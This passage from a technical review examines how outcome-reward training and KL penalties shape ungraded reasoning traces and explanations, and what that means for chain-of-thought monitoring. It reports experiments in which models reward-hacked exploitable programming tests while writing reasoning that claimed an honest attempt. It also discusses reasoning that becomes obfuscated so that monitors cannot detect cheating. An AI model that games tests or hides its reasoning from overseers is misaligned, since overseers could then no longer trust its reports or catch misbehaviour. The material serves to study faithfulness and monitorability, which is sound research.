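$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid s)\approx\eta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[R\sum_t T_s\,K(s,s_t)\,d_t\Big].$$

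Here *s*<sub>*t*</sub> is the text before token *t* in a sampled output, and *d*<sub>*t*</sub> points towards the token the model wrote there. The kernel *K* measures how similarly the network treats the two texts, and *T*<sub>*s*</sub> keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. An update on an answer therefore affects a caveat to the extent that the network processes them similarly.

The similarity can be high even between unrelated texts. Tomihari measured it in two small models, using the vectors each model computes just before predicting a token. The average similarity between different samples was 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in the other, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When these similarities are never negative, the part of the update that depends on them raises the sampled token more than any other token, whatever the context. Rewarding "330" in an answer would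 then make "330" more likely in the reasoning and the caveat too. The kernel has a second part that can offset this, so the overall effect in a given context is uncertain.

Mishra and colleagues found another reason to expect side effects. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with GRPO, a group of eight outputs contributed to the update mostly along about two directions, out of a possible seven. With so few directions, an update can hardly make a useful step more likely without also changing the probability of much of the text around it.

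The side effects may matter most when the grader rewards how an answer looks. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, warn that training final outputs to score well with a preference model could also put pressure on the reasoning, because some of the same weights produce both. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that this happens, and that models trained to produce safe-looking outputs may learn to make their reasoning look safe too, even if the grader never sees that reasoning. The paper also describes the kind of selection in Hu and colleagues' rule, since safe-looking reasoning makes a safe output more likely and is therefore reinforced.

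Korbak and colleagues mention two slower routes that involve people. If human raters see the reasoning when they compare answers, it may influence their preferences, and a reward model trained on those preferences can pass that influence on even if its input never includes the reasoning. Developers may also use the reasoning to spot models that cheat and then fix the training tasks. Over several training runs, that could favour models whose reasoning doesn't reveal their cheating.

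### OpenAI's argument and text after the answer

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that training "effectively searches for" the reasoning that is most useful for reaching a highly rewarded answer. The trace should therefore contain thinking that helps the model, which would make it worth monitoring.

The selection rule supports a weaker version of this view. Training favours more useful reasoning over less useful reasoning, but only among traces that the model samples. It also keeps harmless text that accompanies success, and it stops improving the reasoning once the answers are already right. Reasoning can also be useful to the model without being readable to people.

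OpenAI lists reasons why reinforcement learning might make reasoning harder to monitor, including limits on its length and random drift. Models might also learn to avoid lines of thought that tend to end in low-scoring answers. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, a monitor's ability to predict the model's behaviour improved early and then changed little. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only two runs and measures what a monitor can infer from the reasoning, not whether the reasoning helped.

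The argument doesn't extend to explanations, citations or caveats that come after the answer, because they can't help the model reach it. If the grader doesn't respond to them, the first term in the split rule is always zero, but their frequency can still change. In the original citation example, citations appear in 37.5% of correct outputs and 20.5% of wrong ones. If they come after the answer, selection changes neither percentage. The overall share of outputs with citations still rises at a rate of 0.042, but only because correct answers become more common.

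When the answer is the same, selection therefore does not directly favor a real citation over an invented one, or a true explanation over a false one. Explanations may still improve if the reasoning does, because the model can copy facts from its trace, and shared weights can carry over good habits as easily as bad ones. But neither effect depends on the explanation being right. If explanations stay accurate, it is largely because the model already tended to write accurate ones and training did not change that.

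## The view that the starting model holds ungraded text in place

If explanations stay accurate mainly because the model already wrote accurate ones, it matters how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behavior. Training usually does this with a KL penalty. The penalty covers every token, so one might expect ungraded text to stay roughly the same while the answers improve.

### The best model under a KL penalty

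Let *x* be the prompt, *y* the answer and *z* the rationale, which may come before or after the answer. The reward *r* depends only on the answer. Training tries to maximize the expected reward minus *β* times the divergence from the reference model:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{z,y}\pi(z,y\mid x)\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(z,y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z,y\mid x)}\Big].$$

*Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling* (2026) solves problems of this form with a Lagrange multiplier *λ*, which keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. Setting the derivative for each output to zero gives

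$$r(x,y)-\beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(z,y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z,y\mid x)}+1\Big)-\lambda=0.$$

Solving for the probability gives

$$\pi^*(z,y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z,y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where *Z* rescales the total to 1. The best model is the reference model with each output's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. *Advantage Matching* (2026) notes that this optimum is unique, because the objective is strictly concave in the probabilities. The formula is older than language models. Researchers in control theory derived it in the 2000s, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), people working on language models largely rediscovered it.

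Two outputs with the same answer get the same factor, however different their rationales are. Dividing by the total probability of the answer therefore cancels it:

$$\pi^*(z\mid x,y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z,y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\sum_{z'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(z',y\mid x)}=\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x,y).$$

Among outputs that give a particular answer, the trained model writes the same mix of rationales as the reference model.

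*Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) applies the chain rule for KL divergence to responses grouped by their answers. This splits the penalty for diverging from the starting model into two parts, one for changing how often each answer appears and one for changing the rationales that accompany each answer. Changing the answers can increase reward, but changing the rationales for a given answer only adds to the penalty, so the best model keeps the starting model's distribution of rationales for each answer.

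### Careful and careless rationales

Suppose the reference model writes careful or careless rationales and gives correct or wrong answers, with the probabilities below. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *β* is 0.5. The factor is then *e*² ≈ 7.39 for correct outputs and 1 for wrong ones.

| Output | Reference model | After multiplying | Best model under the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
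| Careful rationale, correct answer | 0.3 | 2.217 | 52.8% |
| Careful rationale, wrong answer | 0.1 | 0.100 | 2.4% |
| Careless rationale, correct answer | 0.2 | 1.478 | 35.2% |
| Careless rationale, wrong answer | 0.4 | 0.400 | 9.5% |

The share of outputs with careful rationales rises from 40% to about 55%, although the grader never reads the rationales. That share stays at 60% among correct answers and 20% among wrong ones. It rises overall only because correct answers go from 50% to 88% of outputs.

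A weaker penalty would produce more correct answers and bring the overall share of careful rationales closer to 60%, but never above it, because 40% of the correct answers would still have careless rationales.

The selection rule from Hu and colleagues leads to the same mixes of outputs. Their idealised training has no fixed reference model, but after time *t* it has multiplied each starting probability by *e*<sup>*rt*</sup>, so it passes through the penalised optimum at *t* = 1/*β*. Without a penalty it continues towards 100% correct answers, and careful rationales still make up 60% of them. The penalty is therefore not needed to keep that share at 60% in the ideal case, but it pulls the mix back when sampling noise or shared weights have moved it.

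That pull requires the full penalty. *Rate or Fate?* also analyses a version that penalises only changes in the overall share of wrong outputs. This version puts no pressure on the mix within the correct outputs or within the wrong ones, so noise could shift either mix and nothing would correct it.

### The same words before a different answer

The result fixes how often each rationale accompanies a given answer, but the accuracy of responses with a given rationale can still change. In the example, responses with careless rationales are correct 33% of the time in the reference model (0.2 out of 0.6) and 79% in the best model. For careful rationales, accuracy rises from 75% to 96%.

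The model can therefore keep its old wording while that wording becomes less informative about what it will do. A reader who had learned to distrust careless rationales would now usually be wrong to do so. Sullivan and Koller describe this change of meaning, which happens when the reasoning stays the same while the answers improve. This account also depends on the model being able to reach the right answer without better reasoning, which may be true for an easy question but not for a long proof.

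The penalty rules out the unlimited drift in their theorem. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best model's distance from human writing, by their measure, exceeds the reference model's by at most 1/*β*. This limit is 2 in the example, where *β* is 0.5, but 1,000 when *β* is 0.001, which allows almost anything.

### When the result applies to a real run

The result describes the optimum, and a real run may stop well before reaching it. The value of *β* then matters, even though it cancels out of the optimal mix of rationales, because it sets how strongly the model is pulled back toward its starting point. Suppose drift has cut the share of careful rationales among correct answers from 60% to 30%. With *β* at 0.5, the penalty is about 0.09 per correct answer, compared with a reward of 1 for being correct. With *β* at 0.001, the penalty is about 0.0002, which sampling noise could easily hide.

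The formula also ignores shared weights, which may prevent a real network from improving the answers without changing the rationales too.

To hold ungraded text in place, the penalty has to cover every token and compare the model with a fixed starting point. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses a *β* of 0.001 and compares the model with a moving average of its earlier versions. *DeepSeek-R1*'s reference also changed during training. In the ideal case, a changing reference does no harm because each new reference has the right mix of rationales. In a noisy run, any accumulated drift becomes part of the new reference, and the penalty helps preserve it.

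The penalty's effect also depends on how the training code applies it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that standard training on human preferences subtracts the penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. If the penalty is part of the reward, the penalty for an unusual answer can also count against the rationale before it. If it is part of the loss, the penalty on the answer's tokens affects only those tokens. If the rationale in the example is treated as one choice and the answer after it as another, then with the penalty in the loss, careful rationales would settle at 53% of correct answers instead of 60%, and at 48% overall instead of 55%. The penalty would still limit drift, but it would not preserve the original mix.

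GRPO's estimate of the divergence adds a further error. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the estimate is correct on average but its gradient is biased. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects the bias because the original estimate could give very large weight to tokens that had become much less likely than in the reference model, and the resulting noise made training unstable.

Finally, the reference model has to be worth preserving. If it tends to invent sources when it answers correctly, the optimal policy will tend to invent them too. The penalty also makes it hard to learn kinds of rationale that the reference model almost never writes, and impossible to learn ones it gives zero probability. For an unfamiliar task, these could include the only correct explanation.

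### Which developers keep the penalty

Published methods from 2025 and 2026 differ on whether to use a penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* applies a penalty to every token and varies its strength by subject, but reports that mathematics can benefit from a weak penalty or none. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) has the setup the theorem describes, with a checker that reads only the final answer and a penalty that ties each response to the base model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a penalty coefficient of 0.001 when training on GSM8K.

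Others leave the penalty out. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trains a model for science and mathematics problems, dropped it because the reference model and the model being trained would not both fit in the memory of two graphics processors. *LORE* (2025), a model for judging search results, had already learned a reasoning format from supervised fine-tuning, and its developers thought a penalty would stop it from finding better reasoning. *Bellman Policy Optimization* (2026) also trains without one.

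Accuracy gives developers little reason to prefer training with or without the penalty, at least for small models. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO averaged 53.4% on five benchmarks with the penalty and 54.0% without it. With the paper's own reward, the model averaged 54.1% with the penalty and 53.3% without it. The paper concludes that the models stayed close to the base model even without the penalty, but similar accuracy doesn't show that they still wrote similar text.

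*APO* (2025) found a clearer trade-off with models that take images as well as text. Removing the penalty sped up learning on reasoning tasks, but the models did worse on general benchmarks. That suggests the penalty protects abilities that the current reward doesn't cover, although benchmark scores are weak evidence about explanations or caveats.

Training without a penalty can still limit how fast the model changes. Many algorithms clip the update when a token's probability has changed by more than a set ratio. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) proves that if clipping keeps every token within that limit, it bounds the divergence between one version of the model and the next. But each bound is measured from the latest version, so many small steps can still take the model far from where it began.

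It isn't publicly known whether the leading closed models are trained with a KL penalty. The UK AI Security Institute notes that most leading open models, including those from DeepSeek and Kimi, are trained with one or an equivalent.

### Reasoning that stays in place and stops being true

A KL penalty that holds reasoning close to the starting model's may not keep it truthful. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom at the institute reproduced an Anthropic experiment on models that learn to cheat, and reported the results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Models trained with the penalty more often cheated after writing reasoning that described an honest attempt than models trained without it. The researchers had compared only one run with the penalty and one without for each of two models, so they treated the penalty's effect as a hypothesis.

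The models had to solve competitive programming problems whose tests had weaknesses that a program could exploit to pass without solving the problem. The system prompt described the weaknesses, told the models not to use them, and told them to make their reasoning faithful to their output. Passing the tests earned four times as much reward as putting the reasoning in the right format. No grader scored the content of the reasoning.

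In a June 2026 follow-up, the same researchers filtered the problems so that the model could solve fewer than 2% of them, which made cheating almost the only way to earn the main reward. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model with three random seeds, setting *β* to either 0.02 or 0 and keeping everything else the same. A language model checked each output for a mismatch between reasoning and action, such as code that used an exploit missing from the reasoning trace. Olmo learned to cheat in both conditions, and its reasoning was consistently less faithful with the penalty (*β* = 0.02) than without it.

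A single pair of runs with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model showed the same pattern. About 70% of its reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty and nearly 100% with it. Since most of the reasoning was unfaithful even without the penalty, the penalty can't be the only cause. UK AISI suggests that Qwen's earlier training on correct solutions may have made it write about honest problem-solving regardless of what it did next.

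Applying the penalty only to the code, and not to the reasoning tokens, cut unfaithful reasoning by roughly half, to about 50%. This is the most direct evidence that pressure on the reasoning tokens contributed to the unfaithfulness. It is less clear why the other half remained, since Olmo's reasoning was largely faithful with no penalty. Shared weights may have carried some of the pressure from the code to the reasoning.

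UK AISI's working explanation is that the penalty for diverging from the reference model suppresses text describing the exploit. The reference model usually writes about solving the problem properly, so a trace about cheating is penalized more. If the model can cheat without reasoning about it first, leaving out the description reduces the penalty without losing reward. *Don't Peek at the Answer* makes a similar argument about a different reward. If changing the answer alone is enough to earn the reward, changing a short answer incurs a smaller penalty than changing a long reasoning trace, because the penalty is summed over tokens.

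The optimum derived above would not necessarily produce this result. It preserves the reference model's reasoning for each kind of output, including the rare outputs that cheat. Suppose the reference model discusses the exploit in 10% of its traces, and uses it after half of those traces and 1% of the others. About 85% of its cheating then follows a trace that discusses the exploit, and the optimum would preserve that share.

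The penalty in these experiments was part of the loss, as in GRPO. Once the model had learned to cheat after any trace, traces that discuss the exploit and traces that don't would earn about the same reward. The penalty is meant to preserve the model's reasoning, but it would then pull the traces back towards the reference model's overall mix, in which only 10% discuss the exploit, even though the model now cheats every time. These numbers are invented, and nobody has tested whether subtracting the penalty from the reward would have kept the reasoning more faithful.

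UK AISI calls the investigation preliminary. It used only three exploits, which were easy to memorise and worked on every problem, so the models had little need to reason about them. A model might have to work out a harder exploit in its trace, and the reward would then favour traces that describe the exploit. The researchers also measured faithfulness with a language model, which can misread reasoning. The result is strongest for Olmo, where the difference appeared with all three seeds.

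Removing the penalty may also cause problems. UK AISI notes that the reasoning might drift and become harder to read. The models that described their cheating also behaved badly about three times as often in separate misalignment tests. Reasoning openly about cheating could make the bad behaviour spread to other situations. Or the tests may have missed bad behaviour in models that had learned to hide their reasoning, a possibility Golechha and colleagues had raised in March.

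### The penalty as a grader

The experiments make more sense if the penalty counts as a second grader. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its approximate size at each token as

$$\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Here *y*<sub>*t*</sub> is any token in the output, including the reasoning, and *s*<sub>*t*</sub> is the prompt plus everything the model wrote before that token. The negative of this expression is the token's score. The score is positive if the token is now less likely than in the reference model and negative if it is more likely. For example, with *β* at 0.02, a token whose probability has risen from 0.1% to 10% in training scores −0.02 × ln(100), or about −0.09. The score depends on how likely the reference model is to produce the text, not on whether the text is true.

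This second grader contributed only about 2% to 3% of the total loss in UK AISI's runs. It could still have a large effect on the reasoning, because the reward for passing the tests put little or no average pressure on text that the model didn't need in order to pass, and even weak pressure in one direction can then determine how that text changes.

Strictly speaking, a component that the main grader ignores is therefore still graded if the penalty covers it. Ablating the reward model's input won't reveal this, because the penalty is computed separately. Finding out which tokens the penalty covers and which reference model it uses requires reading the training code.

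Other parts of training can have a similar effect. UK AISI lists bonuses for keeping the model's token choices varied, and on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own outputs and learns to match a teacher's probabilities for them. A teacher that writes misleading explanations could pass the habit on to the model even if every answer is correct. Sampling settings can also affect ungraded text, even though they add no score. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that leaving out very unlikely tokens during sampling, and applying the same restriction in the update, helped keep the language of the model's outputs consistent.

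UK AISI argues that companies that claim not to optimize their models' reasoning should disclose any such implicit rewards. A statement that no reward model or judge read the reasoning would have been true of these experiments but would have omitted the penalty that made the reasoning less faithful.

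## Do ungraded rationales still support the answer?

A model that cheats while writing honest-looking reasoning is an extreme case. In ordinary training on mathematics or puzzles, answers may improve while the reasoning stops supporting them. "Support" can mean that the steps are correct, that the model relies on them, or that someone else could reach the answer from them. Reasoning can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others, which explains much of the apparent disagreement between studies.

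### Right answers with wrong steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) is an early comparison of errors in answers with errors in reasoning. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K in several ways. In the outcome-reward version, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those that ended in the right number. They trained another version on solutions written by people. Annotators then checked 200 of each model's solutions that had right answers, and the last column gives the share with at least one wrong step.

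| Training | Final solution chosen by | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human solutions, then outcome reward | majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Outcome reward | reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Reward model's score | reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The outcome reward and the human solutions led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but the outcome reward led to more correct answers with flawed reasoning. In a problem about how many face masks a man uses every two days, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the correct answer, 12.

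This doesn't show that the outcome reward made the reasoning worse. Uesato and colleagues give no figure for flawed steps before the training in the first row, and the model in the second row had the advantage of human examples. The only before-and-after comparison is between the second and third rows, where the rate barely changed. The ratings were also noisy. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both annotators reported it, and 31.7% if a report from either one was enough.

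The reward model in the last two rows was trained only to predict whether a solution would reach the right answer. Its predictions still agreed with human labels of the steps 85% of the time, compared with 77% for its own training labels. It evidently responded to the steps, like the Llama outcome model that Xu and colleagues tested, so training against it put direct pressure on the reasoning. Uesato and colleagues caution that mathematics may be a favourable case, because wrong steps seldom lead to right answers there.

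*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) suggests that reward models that imitate people's preferences teach models to write reasoning that scores well, and that users may prefer simple responses to backtracking and apparent confusion. Outcome rewards put less pressure on a model to hide its doubts or leave out a hint that influenced it.

### Counting only sound solutions

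Later studies used harder problems and replaced the annotators with language models, which let researchers follow the reasoning throughout training. Wen and colleagues used this approach to explain why a base model, given enough attempts at each problem, often solves as many problems as the version trained with an outcome reward. They suspected that many of the base model's right answers came from flawed reasoning.

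The usual measure, Pass@*K*, is the chance that at least one of *K* attempts has the right answer. Wen and colleagues' measure, CoT-Pass@*K*, also requires sound reasoning in the same attempt. If *D* of *G* sampled solutions meet both conditions, it is

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K=1-\frac{\binom{G-D}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}.$$

For Pass@*K*, *D* is the number of right answers. Suppose two of four solutions have the right answer, and one of those two also has sound reasoning. With two attempts, Pass@2 is 83% and CoT-Pass@2 is 50%.

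Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after training with an outcome reward. The base model caught up on Pass@*K* as the number of attempts grew. On CoT-Pass@*K*, the trained model stayed ahead on the AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 competition problems, even with 1,024 attempts. The gap was especially clear on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on two easier sets and not at all on Minerva Math, which includes many physics problems, whereas the training had covered only math problems with whole-number answers.

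CoT-Pass@*K* can rise just because the model gets more answers right. With one attempt at a problem, it equals accuracy times the share of right answers with sound reasoning. If accuracy rises from 50% to 80% and that share stays at 60%, CoT-Pass@1 rises from 30% to 48%. As described earlier, the share actually rose during training, which is stronger evidence of better reasoning. On hard questions, though, it rose more slowly than accuracy.

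The model that checked the reasoning assessed its completeness as well as its accuracy, so some of the improvement may reflect more thorough writing rather than better logic.

Other researchers doubt parts of this account. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) reports that in a manual check of randomly chosen outputs, valid reasoning supported most correct answers, especially at larger *K*. If that holds generally, lucky answers explain less of the base model's success than Wen and colleagues think. *FaithRL* (2026) found no meaningful rise in the share of faithful steps under ordinary GRPO. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training with outcome rewards changes a model's outputs but not how it represents arithmetic reasoning errors internally. The written reasoning could still improve, since a model could make fewer errors without representing them differently.

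Wen and colleagues may have seen an improvement where Uesato and colleagues did not because they started with a different kind of model. Wen and colleagues used a base model that often reasoned badly, which left plenty of flawed reasoning to select against. In their before-and-after comparison, Uesato and colleagues started with a model that had already learned from human solutions to fairly easy problems.

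### Two tests of a reasoning trace

Even correct steps may have nothing to do with how a model reached its answer. Yu and colleagues therefore measured whether the model relies on its trace and whether the trace is enough for someone else to reach the answer.

For the causal importance of reasoning (CIR), they cut the trace after each token and make the model answer immediately. Let *p*<sub>*k*</sub> be the probability of the model's original answer after the first *k* tokens, and *p*<sub>*T*</sub> its probability after all *T* tokens. Then

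$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,p_T).$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two yes-or-no distributions with these probabilities. It is zero when the probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart, so CIR is low if the answer is already likely near the start of the trace.

For the sufficiency of reasoning (SR), the researchers delete the answer from the trace and give the rest, *t*′, to a verifier, GPT-4o mini. The verifier answers once with the question *q* and once without it:

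$$\mathrm{SR}=\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y(t')=\hat y(q,t')\big].$$

Here *ŷ* is the verifier's answer, and SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ.

Suppose two models answer "What is 17 × 24?" correctly. To keep the arithmetic short, the table uses only four cuts and base-2 logarithms.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, so I add 340 and 68. | I need to multiply the two numbers carefully. |
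| Probability of 408 after each quarter of the trace | 0.10, 0.10, 0.50, 0.90 | 0.85, 0.85, 0.90, 0.90 |
| Causal importance | 0.30 | 0.002 |
| Verifier's answer with the question | 408 | 408 |
| Verifier's answer without the question | 408 | none |
| Sufficiency | 1 | 0 |

Neither test checks whether the steps are right. Low sufficiency can also be harmless, because a user normally has the question. For example, the trace "double the first number and add the second" fails the sufficiency test, although anyone who can see the numbers could follow it. Under the formula, a trace so vague that the verifier finds no answer either time would score 1.

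Like other ablations, cutting a trace short creates unusual input, which can make the missing text look important. But if a model solves the problem in the first few lines and uses the rest of the trace to check its answer, most cuts change nothing and the average effect is small.

### Forty tasks with an outcome reward

Yu and colleagues used GRPO to train a separate copy of an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and problems with automatic checkers. They scored only the answer. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks.

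Causal importance and sufficiency both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of tasks with smaller gains. The cut-off is approximate. On the hardest problems in a competition mathematics set, accuracy rose by 45 points (from 11% to 56%), but causal importance still rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

Values before training helped predict values after training, with a rank correlation of 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency. This fits the view that ungraded text depends heavily on the starting model, although the starting values leave much of the variation unexplained.

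Some of the worst traces contained no reasoning. On futoshiki, a number puzzle, a Llama model ended up writing "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the prompt. The Qwen model wrote only that the player needed to find the correct number for each cell.

To find out whether the tasks needed written reasoning, Yu and colleagues trained more copies to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, these copies were about 5 points more accurate on average than the ones that wrote reasoning first. On the other tasks, the copies that wrote reasoning first were 18 points more accurate.

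Causal importance can fall even if the traces stay the same. If training teaches a model to answer directly from the question, the answer becomes likely before the reasoning begins, and the trace becomes unnecessary even if it was essential at the start of training. A fall in sufficiency is better evidence that the text itself has changed, because a separate model reads the text to measure sufficiency.

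### Fine-tuning and added rewards

Fine-tuning on a few good examples before reinforcement learning made a large difference. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero and collected step-by-step traces from a stronger model, o3-mini. They removed the final answers from the traces, fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter model on them, and then trained it with the outcome reward as before. The table gives approximate averages at the end of training.

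| Example traces used | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the examples and reached 50% to 63% with the larger sets. Both measures continued to rise during reinforcement learning, so the outcome reward improved on what the model had copied. A likely explanation is that the model had rarely written useful reasoning for these tasks before, and training could reinforce such reasoning only once it appeared in the samples.

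Yu and colleagues also added causal importance or sufficiency to the reward, without any example traces. Rewarding one generally raised the other too, and final accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its trace, so they repeated the test after deleting paraphrases of the question and found that the improvement remained.

With either addition, the reasoning is graded, so the scores are no longer independent evidence that it is good. After training with the causal-importance reward, one trace about rearranging a string of ones and zeros consisted largely of two lists of unexplained numbers, followed by the answer 557. *Why2Speak* (2026), which also tests a reward for answers that depend on the reasoning, warns that comparing single runs can mislead because results vary between runs. Yu and colleagues repeated the causal-importance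 training with three more seeds but lacked the resources to do the same for sufficiency.

Wrong reasoning can also score highly when the reward covers only the answer. In Yu and colleagues' example, a model trained on competition mathematics finds the area between *y* = |*x*| and *y* = 3 − |*x*|. The region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), but the trace describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5). Both happen to have an area of 4.5, so the answer is right. A verifier could follow the trace to 4.5, and the model may well have used it to get there, but it would mislead a student. Wen and colleagues' checker should reject such a trace, so neither their measure nor Yu and colleagues' can replace the other.

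### Model size and the need for written reasoning

The same reward can remove reasoning from a small model and improve it in a larger one. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters to calculate probabilities in networks of ten yes-or-no variables. The reward depended on the answer and its format. Before training, models of all three sizes tried to write out the calculation. Afterwards, the smallest often gave an answer with no calculation, while the other two still showed their work.

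With training, the larger models also moved from often writing one long sum over many variables towards eliminating one or two variables at a time. OpenAI's o4-mini, used as a judge, found fewer errors in their derivations after training. Its error labels matched the first author's in 25 of 30 cases, so the exact error rates are uncertain.

The selection rule could explain both outcomes. The smallest model's written calculations rarely led to the right answer, so they gave it little or no advantage over guessing. In the larger models, calculation often worked, and shorter sums gave them fewer chances to make mistakes. Lu and colleagues similarly attribute the difference to how well each model could reason before training.

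Yu and colleagues' results for other model sizes partly agree. A 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with low scores on both measures for most tasks. A 7-billion-parameter model produced sufficient traces on more tasks, but the causal importance of some traces stayed near zero. Larger models can write clearer reasoning but can also answer more questions without it.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found signs of the same thing in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They trained probes, small networks that predict a model's final answer from its internal activity, and compared them with a language model that read the trace and reported when it contained an answer. On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the probes could identify the final answer almost from the start, long before it appeared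 in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the probes began near chance and improved as the reasoning progressed.

Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the two methods' accuracy rose over the trace. A difference of zero means that they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS, with 0.435 on recall and 0.227 on science. Stopping both models once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on the recall questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy.

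Boppana and colleagues call the unnecessary text "performative", but a probe would give much the same results if the model made an early guess and then checked it. They also studied finished models, so their results show where reasoning matters but not how reinforcement learning changed it.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning makes models rely more on their reasoning. On mathematics problems, it finds that steps are necessary 88% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini and 9% for GPT-5.4, and 91% for DeepSeek's R1-32B and 4% for DeepSeek-V3.2. These pairs differ in much more than one stage of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of outcome rewards. The 32-billion-parameter R1 model also learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and DeepSeek-V3.2 itself went through reinforcement learning. *RFEval* (2026) finds, by contrast, that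 reinforcement learning after other training can make reasoning less faithful, leaving accurate answers with incoherent traces.

A reasoning trace can reveal what influenced an answer even when the question is easy enough that the model didn't need the trace to reach it. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) added hints to questions and tested whether a second model could tell from the trace when a hint had influenced the answer. The second model did better on easier questions. The researchers suggest that on a problem beyond its ability, a model may use the hint without writing down how.

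The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. Xiong and colleagues scored traces by multiplying the second model's rate of correct detections by its rate of correct rejections. The average score was 0.39 after training on problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model usually solved, but 0.21 after training on problems it solved no more than half the time. Most of the improvement came early. For models trained only on mathematics, the score rose by 0.11 in the first 300 steps and went no higher in the next 500.

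The traces did not seem to become more informative because the models relied more on their reasoning. Xiong and colleagues found that as the scores rose, the models' answers tended to attend less to the trace and more to the question. Attention is a weak guide to causes, as the reward-model experiments showed, but they also ran a more direct test, changing the conclusion at the end of a trace and checking whether the answer followed. The results agreed well with the hint scores on most tasks for the larger of their two models, which has 4 billion parameters, but the agreement varied much more for the smaller one.

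### Explanations written after the answer

An explanation that comes after the answer can't affect it, so its causal importance is always zero. It can still be informative if it helps someone predict what the model will do in similar cases.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model answered questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the answer or the explanation came first. Five other models then predicted its answer to a related case that differed in at most two details, once without the explanation and once with it. If *A* is the accuracy of those predictions, the normalised gain is

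$$\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}.$$

For example, if the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of the 30 points of error, for a gain of 0.3. The gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, so every model's explanations helped. They also helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answers, even when those models were stronger. So a model's explanation seems to contain some information about that model's decisions, beyond a plausible argument for the answer.

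Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were so misleading that they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In a dilemma about a car, GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight, which would kill four men, rather than swerve and kill four women. Its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

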